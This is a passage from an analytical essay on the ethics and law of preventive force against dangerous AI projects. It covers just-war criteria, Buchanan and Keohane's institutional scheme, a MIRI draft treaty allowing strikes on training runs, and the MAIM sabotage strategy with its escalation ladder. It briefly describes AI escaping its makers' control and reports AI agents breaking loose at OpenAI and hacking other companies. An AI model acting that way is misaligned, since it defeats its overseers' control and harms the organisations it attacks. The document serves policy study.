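- **Seriousness of threat:** Is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify force on the face of it?
- **Proper purpose:** Is the main purpose to halt or avert that threat, whatever other motives are involved?
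- **Last resort:** Has the Council explored every non-military option, and does it have reasonable grounds for believing that none will work?
- **Proportional means:** Are the scale, duration and intensity of the action the minimum necessary?
- **Balance of consequences:** Does the action have a reasonable chance of success, and is it unlikely to do more harm than inaction?

The panel hoped these questions would make consensus more likely and give states less reason to bypass the Council, though it did not expect them to produce agreement with "push-button predictability". Byrne, reviewing a collection of essays on preemption, quotes a contributor who thought it unwise of the panel to promote preventive force at all. Another problem is that the criteria apply only before the Council decides. They include no later penalty for a government that falsely says it has tried everything else, whereas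 the Buchanan and Keohane scheme would penalize it.

In their 2006 paper, Buchanan and Keohane turned from decisions about war to global institutions in general. They argued that a legitimate institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people could not get without it, and act in line with its own procedures and goals. An institution that fails one of these standards may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to improve.

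They cite the International Monetary Fund as an example of a mismatch between conduct and goals, because in the 1990s it relaxed its lending rules for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI monitoring body that was more lenient with its sponsors' laboratories would have the same fault.

Buchanan and Keohane define accountability as requiring standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone able to penalize it if it does not. But an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has long answered to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its decisions affect. A monitoring body might likewise answer strictly to the governments that fund it and not at all to the country it recommends coercing. Buchanan and Keohane would therefore let outsiders challenge who holds the institution to account, and by what standards.

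Outsiders can see when an institution refuses to answer questions, even though they often cannot tell whether it does more good than harm. If it keeps refusing, Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate. They accept that secrecy is sometimes right but put the burden of proof on the institution. An AI monitoring body could often justify secrecy on safety grounds, but it could still show the evidence to a few reviewers from countries outside its sponsors' alliance.

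### Whether permission would multiply wars

The legal philosopher David Luban, whose essay on preventive war also appeared in 2004, evaluates general rules instead of single wars. A particular preventive war might do more good than harm, but a rule that permitted it would permit many others. Luban concludes that a general permission would make wars too frequent and too routine. He accepts a narrower permission, for serious threats from rogue states. As summarized in Luban (2016), a Russian translation of the essay's central sections, it excludes threats to a country's hopes of higher living standards and threats whose gravity is unrelated to the target's deliberate actions. The philosopher Henry Shue (2005) thought Luban had still largely defended the Bush administration's policy.

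Luban's first exclusion would bar a state from attacking a foreign AI laboratory on the grounds that the laboratory's success would make the state poorer. It is unclear whether his second excludes accidents, since a laboratory trains its system deliberately but does not intend to lose control of it.

The philosopher Steven Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, explains how one preventive war leads to others. It sets a precedent, so the next state to start one meets less condemnation. It also gives aggressors a pretext. Finally, it weakens deterrence, which works only if states expect that restraint will keep them safe from attack. Rivals that lose that expectation may each fear a surprise attack and be tempted to strike first.

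Buchanan and Keohane can reply that they do not propose a general permission, because a state would need approval and would be penalized for false claims. Lee considers a rule that requires an international body's approval, but doubts that it would help enough. Rules against war work best when they draw a bright line, such as a ban on using force first. Judgments about future aggression are controversial and open to bias, even when a committee makes them. This is a strong objection to relying on approval alone, but a weaker one to penalties, which could deter states from acting on a pretext. Penalties would do this only if they were actually imposed, and no state has yet signed a contract accepting them.

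### Harming people who have done nothing yet

Lee (2005) replies directly to the 2004 proposal in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*. He argues that to justify an attack, one must show that the target is liable to it, meaning roughly that the target has done something that makes attacking it no longer a wrong against it. Lee thinks Buchanan and Keohane never show how a state could be liable for aggression that others merely expect. He also considers it a mistake to treat preventive war like a rescue from massacre, where the killers are already doing wrong. Lee adds that the reviewing body is not a court, and that the possibility of it becoming one eventually gives no legal cover to states that want to act now.

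In *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane replied to Lee and maintained that an appropriate institutional process could justify preventive force. A good process makes mistakes about who is dangerous less likely, but it does not change whether the people being bombed have done anything wrong.

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan examines what a person must have done to become liable. In one of his examples, a five-year-old boy has committed no crime, but his genes make him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer, even with the best treatment. Locking him up, as in a quarantine, might be permissible but would wrong him. Society would owe him compensation that it does not owe a convicted criminal, and might have to go to great lengths to make his life normal and happy.

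In another example, a man plans to kill an old enemy whose illness will soon paralyse him. The intended victim has read the plan in the man's diary, but the police dismiss the story as a delusion. McMahan thinks the victim may kill the man first if nothing else will work, and that this would not wrong the man, because he is responsible for the danger. Planning an attack can therefore make someone liable. An earlier wrong can too, if it raises the risk of an attack, as when a violent husband holds his wife captive. McMahan even thinks a firm intention to kill can be enough, though he admits this is unorthodox.

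McMahan thinks preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice. Evidence about what a government will do is usually much weaker than a diary. Most of the people a preventive war would kill are soldiers who may know nothing of the plan, and some would have left the army before any attack. One of his most favourable cases is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which he describes as causing no casualties, although it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

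### Bostrom's argument for preventive powers

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a strong argument on the other side. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Humanity has drawn many good balls and some mixed ones, but not yet a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them at home by heating sand in a microwave oven, civilisation might not have survived their discovery.

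Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few will misuse almost any technology. His main remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global governance.

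A black ball can be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. Bostrom includes technologies with a hidden danger, and gives the example of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. Its designers overlooked a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. An AI that escaped its makers' control would be an accident of this sort. If one such accident could end civilisation, a rule that keeps wars rare is not very reassuring, and waiting for the target to do something wrong could be fatal.

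But Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that global surveillance and government could entrench a tyranny. He also wants an authority that can restrain everyone, which is a different remedy from the one under discussion. If one great power bombed another's laboratory, there would still be no such authority, and the victim would have a new reason to build in secret. His argument therefore gives more support to a monitoring body that all the major powers let in than to one that recommends attacks on those that keep it out.

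### Applying the scheme to an AI project

Neither Buchanan and Keohane nor these critics wrote about AI, so the following application is not theirs. Suppose a government wants to stop the foreign laboratory that the monitoring body's staff suspect of training an uncontrollable AI. The government would give the Security Council the body's finding, with a probability attached, and put money in escrow. The body should sign the contract too, because the case for acting depends on its forecast.

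Several of the panel's criteria would be hard to meet. The government's own companies may compete with the laboratory, which casts doubt on the government's motives. The panel tolerates mixed motives if averting the threat is the main one, and the government could offer some evidence of that by accepting the same limits at home. It would also have to show that it had seriously offered inspections, or help with safety, before turning to force.

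Liability is easier to establish if the laboratory has broken an agreement. Under the kind of agreement that Belfield prefers, a forbidden training run would be a wrong that itself raised the risk, much like the husband's in McMahan's example. Without an agreement, one could extend McMahan's reasoning to hold managers responsible for the danger if they knowingly risk everyone's lives, even though they wish nobody harm. This seems plausible for the managers but not for the night-shift technicians and guards whom a missile would kill. If the laboratory broke no rule and its managers had no reason to see the danger, its position is close to the boy's, and its owners and staff could deserve compensation even if stopping it was right.

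The scheme would be hardest to use where the most advanced projects are. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, so Claude's argument for keeping the veto is strongest in their case. If a coalition of democracies approved an attack on a Chinese laboratory, China would see the coalition as a military alliance, even if it promised to review the attack later.

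### Reviewing a disaster that never happened

In Iraq, investigators could search for weapons after the invasion. But the danger of an AI project lies in what the finished system would do, and if governments stop the project in time, there is no finished system to examine. The absence of a disaster would not show whether the project had been dangerous, since no disaster would be expected either way. The reviewers could not complete the training to find out without recreating the danger.

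They could still examine a good deal of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power records and training logs | Whether the project was as large and advanced as the body had said | Bombing or sabotage |
| The partly trained model | What it could already do when tested in isolation | Hidden abilities, or abilities that would have appeared only with more training |
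| The laboratory's messages and safety tests | Whether staff saw warnings and ignored them | Deletion by the laboratory, or forgery by whoever seized the site |
| The monitoring body's drafts, dissents and estimates | Whether its finding was reasonable and honestly reported | Secrecy, or later editing |

Bombing destroys much of this evidence, while an export ban leaves it in place. Governments that expect a review therefore have another reason to choose milder measures. If a government seizes a site, independent observers should take custody of the records at once, because that government has an interest in what the records show.

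Reviewers will usually find it easier to judge whether the forecast was reasonable than whether it was true. The body could help them by depositing a sealed list of smaller predictions before anyone acts. The list could include how many chips the site holds, when training began, which safety tests the laboratory skipped, and how well the unfinished model will do on a given test. If most of these predictions are wrong, the main forecast deserves little trust. Accurate predictions would show that the body understood the project, though it may still have been wrong about the danger.

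### Whether the monitoring body should pay for its errors

A body that recommends force does not fight the war or pay for it, so it may recommend force too freely. Penalizing the body for its errors may not solve this, because false alarms are much harder to detect than missed threats. If the body clears a project that then causes a disaster, everybody learns of the mistake, but if governments shut a project down over a false alarm, nobody might ever find out.

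Let *p* again be the probability that a project is dangerous. Let *M* be the body's penalty for clearing a dangerous project, *F* its penalty for a proven false alarm, and *q* the share of false alarms that reviewers manage to prove. A body that cared only about avoiding penalties would recommend coercion if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *F*

If the penalty for a false alarm (*F*) equals the penalty for missing a real threat, and reviewers prove every false alarm, the body recommends coercion when the probability that the threat is real (*p*) is above 50%. If reviewers prove only one false alarm in ten, the threshold falls to 9%, which would push the body towards recommending too much force. Making *F* ten times as large would restore the 50% threshold, but the penalties would fall mainly on well-documented false alarms, which would encourage the body to keep poor records.

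The penalties Buchanan and Keohane propose for states that wrongly oppose action have a similar problem. If other states stop the project anyway, reviewers may never be able to show that the opponents were wrong. If nobody stops it and it causes the feared catastrophe, there may be no one left to impose a penalty.

Punishing honest errors would also be unfair. In the earlier example, a flagged project had a 27% chance of being dangerous, so 73% of such flags would be false alarms even if the body reported that chance accurately. Penalties make more sense for conduct that reviewers can establish, such as overstating the evidence, suppressing a dissent or hiding a financial interest in a competitor. The governments that acted should still compensate the target from the escrow if it had done nothing to become liable, even if everyone involved was honest.

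The body could lose its right to recommend coercion for some years if it committed serious misconduct, but keep its right to publish findings. Governments would still hear its warnings, but would have to argue for force themselves.

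## A draft treaty under which a council may recommend attacks on AI projects

In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A council could recommend "Protective Actions", including military strikes, against anyone who continued developing it. The draft supplies much of the detail missing from Karnofsky, who did not specify who would attack whom, and from Buchanan and Keohane, who were not writing about AI.

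Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and admit that no government is ready to sign it. They published a conference version in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### Yudkowsky's call to destroy rogue data centres

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, responded in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a big cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

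In *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, the magazine Vice took this as a call to threaten countries with nuclear attack. It argued that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other's territory, war would follow. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that countries should carry out a conventional strike even if the target threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. He added that a coalition must state clearly in advance what would make it use force, because he thinks vagueness about this led to both world wars.

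The reply corrects Vice about who would use nuclear weapons first, but a conventional strike on a nuclear power could still lead to nuclear war. Yudkowsky openly accepts that risk. Vice's writer thought it absurd to do so over a danger that might never arrive.

Others objected to attacking countries that had not signed an agreement. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that Yudkowsky would attack countries whether or not they had signed. He agreed this was extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

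MIRI's draft keeps the threat against countries outside the agreement and adds conditions. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares.

### A council of two

The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, though it could add members. It would approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites, set policy and the budget, and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body. Every "proactive" decision would need consensus, so either country could block it. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions.

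The technical body does most of the monitoring. It keeps a register of chips, supervises medium-sized training runs, tests new models, and receives information from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which also run their own checks. If delay would be dangerous, the body's head can change the training limits or the list of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

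Other member countries have little say. The Council may invite them to its debates, but it can amend the treaty without their votes. Article III of the earlier version gave them more power, because a conference of all the parties would have set policy and elected the Council. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small group can respond faster. Both points are reasonable, but a French or Brazilian laboratory would be judged by the governments of its two strongest competitors.

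The Council has one advantage over Karnofsky's agency, which depended on a single company. Because the Council's two members, the United States and China, are rivals, neither could use it to target the other's laboratories while sparing its own.

### A limit on arithmetic

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. This chip limit is consistent with the training limits, since 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

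Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their draft treaty instead limits the number of computing operations used in training, which inspectors can check. Under Article II, unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so the monitoring body has to prove only that such a training run took place.

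This presumption is harsh. A laboratory that secretly repeated OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120B would count as trying to build superintelligence, even though OpenAI considered the original model harmless enough to give away. That run took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

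The team answers that, on past trends, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore do what once took 4.5 × 10²⁵. This is a good reason to set the limit low, but a weaker reason to attack a project that exceeds it, because the monitoring body could be right that the project exceeded the limit and wrong that it is dangerous.

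Limits on training also do little about models that already exist. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to do research that would much speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that more capable models would require controls on use as well as on training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2026 post marking a year since the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. A treaty signed now would probably need controls on use from the start.

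### What Articles XI and XII allow

Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining party can take it to the Council, which may order an inspection or ask the technical body to investigate. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violating party give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take Protective Actions.

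Article XII defines those actions. They include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. A party needs "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. The article adds these conditions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate.
- It must be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party first tries measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
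- The party limits harm to civilians where practical, "subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory, change a government or extract resources.
- It publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may delay this for security reasons.
- It stops when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the target verifiably gives up the equipment, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has abated.
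- Other parties may not retaliate against a measured action that meets the conditions.
- The Council reviews every action afterwards, and can respond to a misuse with the same penalties as for any other violation.

Most of this resembles the UN high-level panel's criteria, with a public statement and a later review added. But the draft does not define "credible evidence", so it has the same gap as Karnofsky's plan to act when the agency "suspects" a danger.

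A party does not need a recommendation from the Council before it attacks. Article XII allows "a State Party" to act on credible evidence, and that state decides whether its evidence is credible. A recommendation might still bring allies and make the action easier to defend at home. The treaty does not forbid a party to attack after the Council has declined to recommend an attack.

Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Karnofsky had suggested that Congress might authorise action in advance, on condition that the agency he proposed recommended it. The MIRI draft does not include that condition.

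### A covert run in a country that has joined

Suppose a laboratory in a country that has joined the treaty, but has no seat on the Council, hides 2,000 H100s in a warehouse. It starts a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, the run takes 29 days and breaks the 10²⁴ limit during the sixth. On day 10 an engineer tells American officials, and electricity records support the story. Events might then go like this:

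1. **Day 10:** The United States notifies the country, the Council and the head of the technical body.
2. **Day 11:** The country acknowledges the complaint, just within its 36 hours.
3. **Day 15:** On the last permitted day, it explains that the warehouse is forecasting the weather.
4. **Day 16:** The United States and China agree on an inspection. The country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and meanwhile foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
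5. **Day 17:** Inspectors whom both the country and the United States have approved enter the warehouse and find the training logs.
6. **Day 19:** The Council determines that there was a violation and calls for sanctions. If the laboratory refuses to stop, the Council recommends disabling the chips.

By day 19 the run is about 65% complete. The draft sets no deadline for the Council, so the dates after day 15 are guesses, except for the 24 hours. If the Council argued until day 29, the laboratory would finish the run. The United States could save time by requesting an inspection on day 10, which Article X allows. If China agreed at once, inspectors could be inside on day 11.

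With 10,000 chips, the whole run would take under six days, barely longer than the time the country has to explain itself. But a site of that size is harder to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find it, but they are unsure whether a site with 1,000 chips would be found.

The inspection is the best part of the design, because a country that really is using the warehouse to forecast the weather can prove it within a day by letting inspectors in. But governments would have to agree on a yearly limit, which the draft sets at 20 inspections in each country. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Americans and Soviets were divided over the number of yearly inspections under a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests,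 which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

### The same run in a country that has not joined

If the warehouse is in a country outside the treaty, the Council may ask that country for information, but its government has no duty to reply or to admit inspectors. Article XII still exposes the warehouse to the same attacks.

| Protection | Country that has joined | Country that has not |
|---|---|---|
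| Time to explain | 5 days, unless a party treats the case as an emergency | None guaranteed |
| Inspection that could clear it | Yes, with a say in who inspects | No procedure, though it could invite inspectors |
| Complaint about misuse of force | May bring one to the Council | Must find a member to bring one |
| Necessity, last resort and public statement | Attacker owes these to it under the treaty | Attacker owes these only to the treaty's members |
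| Later review | Yes | Yes, but with no right to take part |
| Compensation for a false alarm | None | None |

Article XII applies to activities "in violation of" the treaty's limits, but a country that never signed the treaty cannot violate them. Its government might not know the current limits, because the head of the technical body can change them overnight.

The ban on reprisals also fails in the most important case, a strike on a country outside the treaty. That country has not promised to refrain from retaliating, and its allies may have promised to defend it. China, for example, has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. If China joined the draft treaty, North Korea stayed out, and the United States destroyed a North Korean data centre, the 1961 treaty would require China to help North Korea, but the draft treaty would forbid China to treat the strike as a provocation.

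A country that withdraws from the treaty must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After withdrawing, it can still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

### Whether the United States or China could block a finding

If the warehouse were in Nevada or Guizhou, the Council would probably be useless. Inspections need consensus, and no rule makes an accused member step aside, so the American or Chinese government could refuse the inspection and then block the finding. Even if a finding is not a "proactive" decision, a term the draft does not define, a council of two has no majority without the accused member.

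The same problem affects the later review. If the United States attacked a foreign data centre, it could block the Council from declaring the attack disproportionate. The draft has no equivalent of the veto-proof review votes in Buchanan and Keohane's scheme.

The accusing power would still have its own intelligence services and its right to act alone. A Chinese government convinced that an American laboratory was cheating could sabotage it without a finding from the Council, and the treaty would forbid the United States to retaliate if the sabotage met the treaty's conditions. An American president would be very unlikely to comply. The draft therefore relies much more on mutual fear than on the Council to restrain the two countries with the most advanced projects.

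The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea of short-notice inspections, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. MIRI's draft could copy this rule if its Council were larger, but the United States and China might then refuse to join.

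### Whether self-defence stretches this far

The draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, as *Article XII* of the earlier version did. MIRI's *Summary* describes the agreement as acknowledging a right of states to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Few governments recognise such a right today. A training run is not an armed attack, and many of the actions the draft calls "pre-emptive" would be preventive.

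Israel's 1981 attack, which Yudkowsky cited, does not show that the law already permits such strikes. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Israel was right to attack, but noted that the attack was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. Scher and colleagues cite later attacks on Iraqi and Iranian weapons sites, and say that such precedents show what is feasible but do not show what will work.

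For countries that join, consent is a better legal basis than self-defence. A government can invite foreign troops, and African Union members agreed in the Union's founding treaty that it may intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier remains valid if the government objects at the time of the intervention. The African Union also requires a decision by its assembly, whereas the MIRI draft lets one state decide.

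A treaty cannot bind countries that never consented to it, but the UN Security Council can impose obligations on them. In resolution 1540 (2004), the Security Council ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for acting against a country that withdraws. Those sanctions were lawful because they came from the Security Council. A coalition of the United States and China would have a better chance than most of getting such a resolution, since they hold two of the five vetoes. Yet the draft treats an appeal to the Security Council as one of several steps to try before using force, and does not require the Security Council's approval.

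Rewards might persuade more countries to join than any legal argument would. In its announcement of the draft, MIRI suggests giving members access to AI infrastructure and, as stronger pressure, imposing economic sanctions and visa bans on countries that stay out.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Article XI of the draft borrows heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention's Article XII, a conference of all the members can suspend a country's rights if it ignores requests to comply. For serious breaches the conference can recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law", but the article does not authorise force. The conference takes the gravest cases to the United Nations. Scher and colleagues attribute the power to recommend collective measures to the Convention's Executive Council, but under Article XII it belongs to the conference, where two thirds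 of the members voting can decide a disputed question and no country has a veto.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. A joint inquiry by the United Nations and the Convention's inspectors later blamed the Syrian government for further attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the inquiry's renewal. The Convention's members then voted, against Russian opposition, to let their own organisation name those responsible. In April 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria missed a 90-day deadline to declare its weapons, and in April 2021 the conference of the Convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights. In November 2023 the conference recommended collective measures, including steps to keep certain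 chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria.

The Convention could thus reach a finding that a great power opposed, which the MIRI Council could not do if that power were a member. But the suspension came four years after the attacks, whereas the covert training run in the example takes 29 days. Syria had still not fully accounted for its weapons when rebels overthrew its government in December 2024.

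The United States struck a Syrian air base in April 2017. A year later it attacked three more sites with Britain and France, before inspectors had reached the scene of a suspected chemical attack in Douma. No part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's organisation had recommended these strikes. Rules like those in the MIRI draft would not have prevented them, but the attackers could have cited a treaty to justify them.

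### Baruch's refusal of a veto

In June 1946 the United States proposed abolishing the veto for this kind of case. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and Baruch said "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

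The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations and could expect to lose any vote on punishment. It proposed to ban and destroy atomic bombs first and to keep the veto. In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved its report, which was based on the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version, later wrote that the language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to drive the Russians away.

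Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, nobody can outvote the United States or China. This removes the main Soviet objection to Baruch's rule and makes it easier to imagine both countries signing, but it also means the Council can punish only other countries. Baruch's rule would have applied to everyone on paper, although the Soviets had good reason to doubt that a majority friendly to Washington would ever use it against the United States.

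### Why the draft is so explicit about force

Arms control treaties often leave the possibility of attack unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement, and it works better if everyone knows what will provoke a response. Writing the power down also lets them limit it, for example by banning annexation and requiring a public statement. This is a fair point, since governments will sometimes attack even without such a clause, and published conditions give others a standard for criticising them. But an explicit clause also gives a government that wants to attack a competitor a respectable justification.

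*The Coalition* (2025), a follow-up essay from MIRI, is much less optimistic about deterrence. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Hitler. It argues that some powerful people will be so tempted by the prospect of winning the race that no threat can deter them, and that the coalition must therefore defeat their projects. If that is right, members would have to use Article XII fairly often, and the lack of protections for countries outside the treaty would matter more.

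The team accepts these drawbacks because it thinks the alternatives are worse. Two of its members, Barnett and Scher, had already judged in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that every path they considered except an international halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues give a similar reply to the worry that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. They concede that a government could abuse central control of chips, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. The draft would have American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, and a footnote raises the idea of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But they expect a much greater danger if the race continues. Whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power, and perhaps one to ten people would control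 it. They note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and suggest that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already believes superintelligence is near. It also concerns what governments might do to their own citizens, while Article XII covers action against other countries. Other members may attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments. The Council must consider these but may reject all of them, including proposals to narrow Article XII or end the halt.

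## Deterrence by sabotage, with no monitoring body

Under a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state would watch its rivals' AI projects, decide for itself when one had become too dangerous, and sabotage it. MIRI's draft treaty would also let a member attack an AI project without waiting for the treaty's Council, but MAIM would have no council at all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They were partly predicting how great powers would behave anyway and partly advising on how to make that behaviour less dangerous.

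### Why a state would sabotage a rival

Suppose an American laboratory is close to building superintelligence and China is some way behind. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give several reasons why China would want to stop the laboratory. It might reach a stage they call intelligence recursion, in which AIs do the research on better AIs without human help. A lead of a few months could then grow so large that China never caught up, and the United States might invent weapons that made China's nuclear forces useless. The United States could promise to use its AI peacefully, but nobody could hold it to this afterwards. If the laboratory lost control of the AI, China would be in danger along with everyone else.

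China therefore has a reason to act whether it expects the laboratory to succeed or to fail. A state acting for itself need not distinguish between these two dangers, though a monitoring body that claimed to speak for everyone would have to. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Existing law offers little support for this view, but they expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes.

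The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAD deters by threatening retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state stops a rival's project before it can finish. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, objects that peace lasted in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used the comparison to teach the idea, and that their argument depends on features of AI.

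### From espionage to missiles

One such feature is that AI development is easy to disrupt. The largest training runs need billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings so big and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, a single run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city, so an attacker could also target the electricity supply. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

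The mildest step is spying, which states already do. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what China might do after that, from the least severe to the most:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
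5. Tactical nuclear strikes on the same kinds of target.
6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a wide area.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), thinks the later steps are far less likely than the early ones.

MAIM's supporters want governments to make this ladder predictable. Rivals would talk regularly about which activities would provoke sabotage, and would begin with small disruptions to show they are serious. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. Inspectors could eventually replace some of the spying.

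Supporters also ask states not to protect their AI projects too well. If a rival can disrupt a laboratory with a cyberattack, it has less need to use missiles. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. But a laboratory that is open to sabotage is also open to theft, which makes it harder to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, another aim of the original strategy.

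### Red lines that nobody can see

To deter a rival, a state has to make clear what would provoke it. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose intelligence recursion as the main red line. Delaney points out that this line is fuzzy, because AIs can take over research a little at a time. The leading country could also enlarge its training runs so gradually that its rival never finds an obvious moment to object. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, worried that recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave the rival no time to respond.

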